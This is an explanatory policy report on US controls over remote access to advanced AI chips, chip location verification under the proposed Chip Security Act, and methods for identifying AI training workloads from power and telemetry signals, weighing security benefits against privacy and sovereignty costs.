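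BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shoppers or social media users. To qualify, a system must do nothing else and must not generate new content. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

### Know your customer's customer

BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it. The checks must cover whether any of the centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a Group D:5 country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of this information. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that later providing restricted companies with computing above the limit would require one.

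If a foreign data centre refuses or is unable to give a supplier enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Unless the supplier can resolve the doubt, it cannot safely ship without a licence. No provision directly orders the data centre to answer the supplier's questions, but one that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to break that promise to receive its next delivery of chips.

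If a data centre begins serving restricted companies above the limit after installing its chips, BIS considers the change of use a transfer that needs a licence. This applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. Operators therefore have to keep checking, even after the chips are sold, who owns their customers and how much computing the restricted ones can use.

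Data centres that already provide restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Since BIS published the rule on 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by then will not be enough, and that BIS did not define "significant". A separate 30-day allowance covers chips already on their way. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December, still gave the February deadline.

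BIS had already used chip sales to require customer checks inside China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would deny licences for certain chip exports to China and introduced case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

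### Five countries and a monthly report

Another part of the November rule applies regardless of who rents the computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries that BIS considers more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

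The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS a monthly report on the products, their TPP, the parties and the destination. American companies still need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing above the limit from data centres abroad. President Trump has also spoken of restricting the data centres that American companies run overseas, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

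### What the rule makes visible

| Level of information | What the data centre has to know | What others may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who owns or controls its customers, and sometimes whom those customers serve | Suppliers receive information about the checks and must be able to give it to BIS |
| Quantity | How much TPP restricted companies can use | Suppliers need to know whether the total exceeds the limit; BIS receives the TPP of reported shipments |
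| Location | Which of its sites are linked | BIS receives the destinations of reported shipments |
| Type of workload | Whether a system only makes recommendations, if the exception is to apply | BIS receives a report when a supplier relies on the exception |
| Content | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

The most unusual flow of information is from the data centre to the chip supplier, which now has to ask about the customers who rent its chips. How much the supplier learns depends on how companies interpret this duty. National Law Review's article on the new "toaster" concludes that the supplier must collect the data centre's customer screening. Legal 500's article on "supercomputing capabilities" describes a narrower duty to verify that the data centre checks who owns its customers. The supplier could perhaps do this by reviewing the data centre's procedures and a signed statement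 of the results, without receiving customers' names.

A customer list would tell a supplier which companies use each data centre, including companies that have nothing to do with China, and the supplier may sell to their competitors. A statement that restricted companies have access to 4 million TPP, for example, would let the supplier apply the limit without learning any customer's name. BIS could reduce the intrusion considerably by confirming that such a statement is enough and by giving suppliers a way to check it when they have specific doubts. Licence applications would presumably still identify the restricted companies.

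Customers' data, code and models can remain hidden, but someone has to establish what the computers are doing to claim the exception for recommender systems. A supplier could accept the customer's word. Because "exclusively used" is a strict condition, though, a cautious supplier may want evidence from the machines.

### Did Congress authorise this?

The 2018 Act lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Renting out computing is a service, and BIS had told companies for many years that such services were outside the regulations. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

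The objection is stronger because BIS had supported the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill to add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act covers. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would allow controls where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then issue licences for remote access and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to close what it called a "dangerous loophole". The bill has not become law and will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress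 ends in January 2027.

House members also introduced a Cloud Security Act in June, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill's sponsors considered existing controls on chip sales inadequate for rented computing.

BIS replies that the rule is a "logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On this view, BIS is still regulating chips. A supplier who knows that the chips it ships will serve a Chinese company needs a licence because of that end use, just as a supplier of machine tools may need one if the buyer makes missile parts. An agency can also ask Congress for clearer authority without conceding that it has none.

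This defence of the rule is reasonable for new shipments. It is also plausible for an operator that takes on Chinese customers later, since the regulations already define a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. It is much weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and has served the same Chinese customers ever since, because neither the end use nor the end user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition the licence due in February would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", so BIS may be relying mainly on the operator's need for more chips.

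BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing remotely, and it recommends that companies that broke the rule report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that earlier in November Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 has good reason to complain about this reinterpretation, whether or not the new limit is lawful.

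The civil-liberties problem is that if BIS already has power over remote access, Congress doesn't have to debate how far that power should extend. BIS could then issue another interim rule that lowers the limit or changes who must be checked, before hearing any public comment.

### Choosing companies by nationality

Apart from the exception for recommender systems, the limit depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company that forecasts the weather faces the same limit as one that supplies the Chinese army. So do companies from countries such as Haiti, Lebanon and Iraq, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists among the arms-embargoed countries.

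Supporters can answer that the controls on buying chips already use this test, and that it would make little sense to let a company rent 10,000 chips that it is barred from buying. BIS also reviews applications case by case, so the weather company could receive a licence. One of BIS's reasons for the original controls in 2022 was that the Chinese government was using AI to "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". Limiting that government's access to chips may therefore protect some people's liberties, though the limit applies equally to Chinese companies that play no part in the monitoring.

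The better objection is that customers who aren't restricted have to be checked too. As under the 2024 proposal, a data centre has to learn who owns all its customers before it can tell whether restricted companies exceed the limit. BIS could exempt small customers from the ownership checks, but a Chinese company might then divide its order among many small firms.

The wording on ownership refers to persons "located in" the listed countries, so it should not affect a Chinese citizen who owns a start-up and lives in Singapore. But a data centre that could lose its chip supply may ask about nationality anyway, or turn the start-up away. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule has had a large effect, but the figure does not separate out the business that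 BIS would have allowed.

National Law Review points out that section 744.24 does not apply to chips installed in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported. Because the 2024 identification proposal has not been finalised, an operator in Malaysia may need to know more about its Chinese customers than an operator in Virginia does. This weakens the security case, unless BIS is content for Chinese companies to rent where American authorities can more easily cut them off.

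### The burden on other countries

A Malaysian company that rents computing to a Chinese one may need permission from the US government even if it obeys the laws of both Malaysia and China. Using servers built outside the United States does not remove this requirement, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and placing foreign companies on the Entity List.

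The United States replies that these countries' data centres have been used to get around the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about sixty times the power of the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described earlier. The estimate is a stronger argument for stricter checks on where chips go than for asking about every customer of a data centre that still has all its chips.

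Some governments in the region are planning monitoring of their own. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then compare the two figures. For example, 20,000 H100s should need about 25 megawatts, so if a centre had imported that many but drew only 5, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. The comparison requires no customer names, but it cannot show who is renting the chips. It also depends on honest declarations, which is one reason some American lawmakers want chips that can report their own location.

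## Can chips be made to report where they are?

An advanced AI chip can prove its identity over a network, and the time its reply takes to arrive limits how far away it can be. Engineers have used this principle to build a working location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use its software to verify where their chips are. Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The check discloses little about the people who use a chip. Critics worry more that the system could be extended to switch chips off.

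### Distance from delay

Shao's law-journal note *Chip Wall* (2026) divides methods of locating a device into those in which the device reports its own position, those based on the layout of the network, and those based on delay. A chip could report its position by satellite navigation, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals for AI chips therefore rely on delay and use a "landmark", a server whose position the verifier already knows.

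The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key it uses for attestation and returns the signature, which tells the landmark which chip has answered. The landmark also measures how long the answer took. Because signals travel at a limited speed, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

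Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

Suppose a company may use its chips in Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there through fibre would take about 20 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, it would take about 13. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere further north in China.

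If a smuggler moved the chip to China and left an ordinary computer in Malaysia to respond in its place, the response would take noticeably longer. The computer would not have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the challenge to China and wait for the signature. The chip could not sign responses in advance, because the number is new each time. All this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could put it in a cheap device near the landmark and impersonate the chip.

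A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may have moved, the network may be busy, or someone may be adding delay on purpose. Added delay enlarges the area in which the chip could be, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats this as grounds for suspicion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can narrow the area by combining measurements from several landmarks. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

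The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. A signal on an ordinary internet connection can take longer than that to cross a city.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes further ways to cheat. If a verifier assumes that internet traffic takes its usual roundabout route, a smuggler with a fast private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is. The verifier can prevent this by assuming the highest speed that physics allows, but the circles then grow and fewer honest owners can prove where their chips are. Someone who took over a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

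A more basic weakness is that the check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, whereas smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A stolen chip would never report, and officials would notice only if they had a list of the chips that should be reporting. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a central registry of chips and their assigned locations.

### What the check reveals

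A successful check shows which chip replied, that it is switched on and roughly where it is. The landmark does not need the data the chip is processing. Transformer notes that the method does not give an exact position. For a hospital with its own AI servers, the check would reveal less about their location than the delivery address the seller already has.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it or for what. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the podcast's co-host Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese users can reach computing power equal to almost a million H100s in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. That is about as much as all the Chinese-designed AI chips in China provide. The rented chips could pass every location check, because they are where they should be. The November 2026 export rule is meant to address this by making suppliers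 ask about data centres' customers, which intrudes on those customers' privacy much more than location checks do.

A registry of who has each chip could make location checks more revealing. If officials know only that chip 4,817 is within 300 km of Singapore, they know almost nothing about any person. If they can also look up who has the chip, they can link that location to a person or company. This is more intrusive if the registry lists the people who rent from a data centre as well as the company that runs it.

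### Inspectors and embassies

Governments can also send an inspector to the data centre to compare serial numbers with the export records, examine a sample of the machines and take photographs. Avellar and Grunewald rate both inspections and delay-based checks as highly effective, but only inspections as invasive. An inspector may see the data centre's layout and equipment, while a landmark server receives only a signature and a time.

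Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the conspirators filled racks with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

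Avellar and Grunewald discuss an alternative that requires no inspection or new software. An official would pick chips at random from a registry and ask the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chips to China would struggle to comply in time. Data centres already replace failed chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study), so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. The embassy would learn nothing about the data centre's customers, but it would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips.

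Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the delay-based method would require under $1 million of firmware work and a worldwide network of landmarks costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise and Dohmen work, found the method more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that a small number of inspections should supplement it. This combination also makes sense for privacy, since inspectors would enter fewer buildings than under inspections alone.

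### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The House version, as first introduced, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, before export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

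By the same deadline, the Secretary must require export licence holders to report promptly when they obtain "credible information" that a chip is not at its licensed location, has gone to a different user or has been the target of tampering. The duty does not require them to investigate.

The text lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of each exported chip, and require licence holders to supply the information. It does not define "end-user". If the term means the data-centre operator, the record is an inventory of equipment, but if it includes those who rent the chips, the record becomes a list of customers, which the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have left with providers. It directs the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" only for additional security mechanisms that might follow later, not for the location checks or the record.

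Companies could use methods other than landmark servers, because the 2025 text accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. A draft submitted to the House Rules Committee in July 2025 listed options including periodic audits at the user's site, certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for, and delay-based checks. An operator that keeps its machines off the internet for security could then accept an inspector instead of opening a connection.

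The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, senators moved to add it and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defence bill. By November, the Senate's version of that bill contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

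Eastland, a reporter for Bloomberg, wrote on 4 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved including the three bills in the defence bill, the last consent that congressional leaders needed. The Act is set to require that AI chips sent abroad have either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory. People familiar with the negotiations said the three bills had changed little, but the leaders had not yet released the final wording. The Act is not law, and its deadlines and the scope of its record could still differ from the earlier texts. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of this one, such as military cooperation with Israel.

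Whether the Act is proportionate depends partly on how much smuggling there is. Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant in October, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the research group C4ADS used trade records to identify $13.4 million of Nvidia chips routed through South-East Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. The group counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. These figures measure different things, and smuggling is hard to measure. But together with the 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis estimated, they make it hard to describe the problem as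 trivial.

The Act's sponsors also present tracking as a way to relax other restrictions. The 2025 text says better security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. A buyer in Malaysia might well prefer a chip that proves its location to no chip at all. But the text only asks officials to recommend such changes, and does not promise easier access for countries whose buyers accept tracking.

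### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across several data centres. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald describe Nvidia's work on software that locates chips by timing their communication with Nvidia's servers and is due to appear first on its Blackwell chips.

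On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some customers, as Congress prepared to question its chief executive about how its chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some foreign cloud providers specialising in AI will have to use the tool to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia did not name the providers, but *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) suggests that Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius could be among them.

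Nvidia has made this a condition of doing business, without waiting for the Act. A provider that objects can negotiate or look for another supplier, but it has no public rule to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. The arrangement could still give American officials information about equipment in countries where they have no right to enter a data centre.

Fleet Intelligence could also reveal more than a location check does, because Nvidia designed it to monitor performance. Performance figures can show what type of workload a chip is running, which an auditor does not need to know to verify its location. A narrower version would send the auditor only the chip's identity and approximate position, and leave the performance figures with the customer.

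### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had asked Congress to review technical feasibility fully before legislating. Transformer reports that some critics thought 180 days was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

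That timetable matters less if the chips already have what they need to report their location. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show that its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. Manufacturers would then mainly have to update firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that this could take as little as six months. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of software engineers without specialist backgrounds built the H100 prototype in a few weeks.

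Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private than its trade association was. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act and once designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the idea, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. This is one lawmaker's account of a private conversation, though Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe.

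It is therefore hard to call location checks infeasible, at least for establishing which country or region a cooperative owner's chips are in. It is fairer to call them untested. A prototype on one chip shows that the timing works, and a tool that customers run willingly shows that it works on a large scale, but neither shows how often the check would catch a smuggler with money and time to prepare, or how often it would cast suspicion on an honest owner with a bad connection. Officials could reduce the harm from such errors by treating a failed check as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald recommend roughly this, followed by video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

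The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate security objection. Any function that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes, and an attacker who found one might reach the system behind it. Engineers can reduce this risk by isolating the location function from the rest of the chip as much as possible, but they cannot eliminate it. The bill's 2025 text requires the Commerce Department to study whether later mechanisms would create new weaknesses, but it requires no such study before the first location requirement takes effect.

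### Would customers go elsewhere?

American chipmakers fear losing foreign customers who don't want a supplier, or the US government, to know where their computers are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the possibility that buyers will look for suppliers free of American tracking. China has an interest in encouraging them. When senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

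For now, few buyers of leading chips have a good alternative. Transformer describes Huawei and other Chinese suppliers as far behind in quality and scale. Moran reports that shares in IREN and Nebius rose by about 9% after Nvidia's announcement, so investors seemed unworried, though share prices move for many reasons and the companies' customers may have concerns that their shareholders do not. The objection will be stronger if Chinese chips improve, and it is strongest for foreign governments and defence companies, which have good reason to keep the location of their computing secret from a foreign power.

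### Home graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards use technology similar to AI chips. *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) reported that the Act would force chipmakers to add location tracking to high-end gaming cards as well as AI processors. The Act's 2025 text identified products by export classification and did not mention gaming cards. The June 2026 version excludes them.

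The exclusion matters a great deal for privacy. Tracking a data-centre chip reveals which building houses a company's equipment, but tracking a gaming card in someone's home creates a rough record of where that person lives, including when they move house or take the computer to university. The security case is also weaker for a single gaming card than for a shipment of 10,000 data-centre chips.

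### Locating a chip and disabling it

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia answered that its products had no hidden means of remote access or control, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). According to the same report, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said officials were discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves that would improve location tracking.

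In a published location check, the landmark sends the chip a number and receives a signature, and the chip keeps working whatever the result. The check is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it isn't secret, bypasses no security and, unlike the Clipper chip of the 1990s, gives officials no way to read anything. Disabling a chip would also require firmware that stops it on command or prevents it from running without permission.

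| Mechanism | What happens to the chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or certified inventory | Nothing | An option in versions of the Chip Security Act |
| Location check by delay | It signs a reply and keeps working | Prototype for the H100; an option in versions of the Act |
| Geofencing | It restricts itself in certain places | Discussed by researchers; the amended Act says it is not required |
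| Remote kill switch | It stops when someone sends a command | Nvidia denies having any; the amended Act says it is not required |
| Licence to operate | It will not go online without a valid licence | Foster plans a bill for 2027 |

The worry that locating chips would lead to disabling them has a basis in what supporters of tracking have written. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the delay-based method, says regulators might in future lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once chips have the mechanisms to do this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a chip could work out its own location and limit its operation accordingly.

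The Act's 2025 text ordered the Commerce Department to study, within a year, ways to verify workloads and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary judged any mechanism in the study appropriate, exporters would have had to install it within two more years, without another vote in Congress.

The 2026 text drops both subjects from the study. It also says that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a real protection, because it stops officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* therefore goes too far when it cites this wording as proof that the Act "explicitly forbids" such devices.

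If a system for locating chips were later extended to disable them, the change would most likely come through a firmware update. Manufacturers can already change how their chips behave by issuing new firmware, but an operator who distrusts an update can decline to install it. If the law required chips to stay connected and run approved firmware, operators would lose much of that freedom, and a later update could restrict chips already in use. A law could guard against this by letting operators inspect the location software and by barring updates that restrict a chip without the operator's consent.

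Foster wants to go further than the Act. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up. According to Infobae, he has since announced a proposal for 2027 that would require anyone running an advanced processor to have a licence, and each processor to verify its licence before going online.

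A licence of this kind could be a small signed file that the chip checks against a key in its hardware. If the file had an expiry date, the issuer could disable the chip by declining to renew the licence. This would address a weakness of location checks, which can show officials that a chip is probably in China but leave it working there. A smuggled chip that needed a new licence every few months would soon lose most of its value.

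It would also give the issuer power over every lawful user. An error in the licensing system, or an attack on it, could stop a hospital's servers. A government could also threaten to withhold renewal from a foreign country in a trade dispute or from a company it disliked. Foster has not yet published a text, so it is unclear whether the licences would expire, whether chips inside the United States would need them, or how an owner could appeal against a refusal.

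## Can anyone check what a computer is doing without reading its data?

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is training a chatbot or forecasting rain. Governments that regulate large training runs need to tell these uses apart. The obvious way is to read the customer's code and data, which is what critics of monitoring fear most.

Researchers have proposed two ways to check what a computer is doing without reading its data. A monitor can infer the type of workload from outside signals such as power draw, or the hardware can check the workload itself and release only the result. Inference already works quite well when users cooperate, but it gives little indication of whether a model is dangerous. Hardware checks could provide more relevant information, but they are much less mature.

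### Signals from outside the job

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a compute provider can learn about a workload without opening the customer's files. Six commercial providers interviewed for the paper said they often already collected this kind of information to understand workloads and improve their services.

| Signal | What it reveals about the job | Do providers have it? |
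|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours used | The most computing the job can have used | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working together | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic with the internet | Whether the job is likely to be serving outside users | Yes, and some bill for it |
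| Counters inside the chip | How fully the job uses the processor and memory | Some do |

A customer's bill is enough to clear most customers, because a job cannot use more computing than its chips can supply at top speed. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, so those chips cannot have trained a model that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 in that time. Counting chips at top speed was a drawback in Egan and Heim's scheme because it overstated what honest developers had used. Here the overestimate helps customers, since anyone whose maximum possible use is below the threshold is certainly below it in actual use.

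For usage above the threshold, the bill does not show what the chips were doing. The customer could have trained one large model, trained many small ones or answered queries from the public. To tell these apart, researchers record signals from known types of jobs and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which type.

The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from tests on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues doubt the figure would hold in a commercial data centre. Researchers in this field have mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

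Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a wider range of hardware. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the chips, including power, temperature, memory use and processor activity. The jobs included training language models, answering queries, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Without access to the models, data or code, their classifier distinguished training from the other jobs with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

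These results are only as reliable as the counters. A cloud provider monitoring its customers can be fairly confident in the counters, because the customers do not control the underlying machine, but a regulator monitoring the provider cannot. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the chip would have to protect the readings from tampering and sign them, and that the regulator would need proof that nobody had changed the classifier.

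With a separate sensor, a regulator does not have to trust the operator's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, a step that inference does not include. But the experiment involved only one chip, and a regulator would need access to the inside of the operator's servers to repeat it.

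Metering the power supply of the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for telling training from inference this way. In a large training run, the chips compute together for a fraction of a second, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the mix of users' queries constantly changes.

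The beat of a real training run drifts, since every chip has to wait for the slowest. The method therefore divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping slices and looks for a beat that stands out in slice after slice without changing its frequency abruptly:

score = (total prominence of the beat − penalties for changes of frequency) ÷ number of slices

The method classifies a score above a set limit as training. With two readings a second, it detected nearly all undisguised training runs. With a faster meter, it detected at least 96% across a range of drift speeds, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But Kimpson and colleagues tested it entirely on simulated power data, and they had not checked their simulation of inference against real measurements. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for power-based detection, so a simulated rate is progress, but it is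 not a sound basis for accusing anyone.

Customers can also disguise their workloads or divide them up, so results from cooperative users show these methods at their best.

Outside signals can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements to recover a model's design and weights. Some have reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model process each word. A sensor that records too much detail could therefore expose content it was not meant to collect. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, keeping only one reading in 256 had little effect on accuracy, so a regulator could require a much slower sensor. A building's meter that takes two readings a second probably reveals much less.

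### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 jobs in a year, of which 100 are large training runs. Its classifier catches 99% of the large training runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The classifier labels 99% of all jobs correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct. If the false-positive rate were 3.06%, as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, there would be about 30,600 false alarms. Accuracy figures do not show this problem because training makes up a far larger share of test sets than of the provider's ordinary jobs in this example. It made up 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs.

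The effect on innocent customers depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers what they intend to run, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate further where necessary. At two hours per alarm, one analyst would need about ten years to get through all 10,098.

If a classifier mistook a customer's weather simulation for training, the customer would have to explain it, and the most convincing way might be to show the code or data. Monitoring that uses only outside signals can therefore still lead to people inspecting content, and in this example nearly all the customers affected would have done nothing wrong.

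A false alarm would do more harm if the provider acted before investigating. Heim and colleagues list measures providers could take against customers who break the rules, including stopping a workload, reducing the customer's computing power and reporting the customer to the authorities. A hospital could lose access to its diagnostic software because of a false alarm. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given the possible consequences of a mistaken report to a regulator.

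False alarms would affect some customers more than others. Kimpson and colleagues point out that ordinary jobs with a regular cycle, such as processing queries in bulk, can resemble training. A company that ran such a job every night might trigger an alarm every night.

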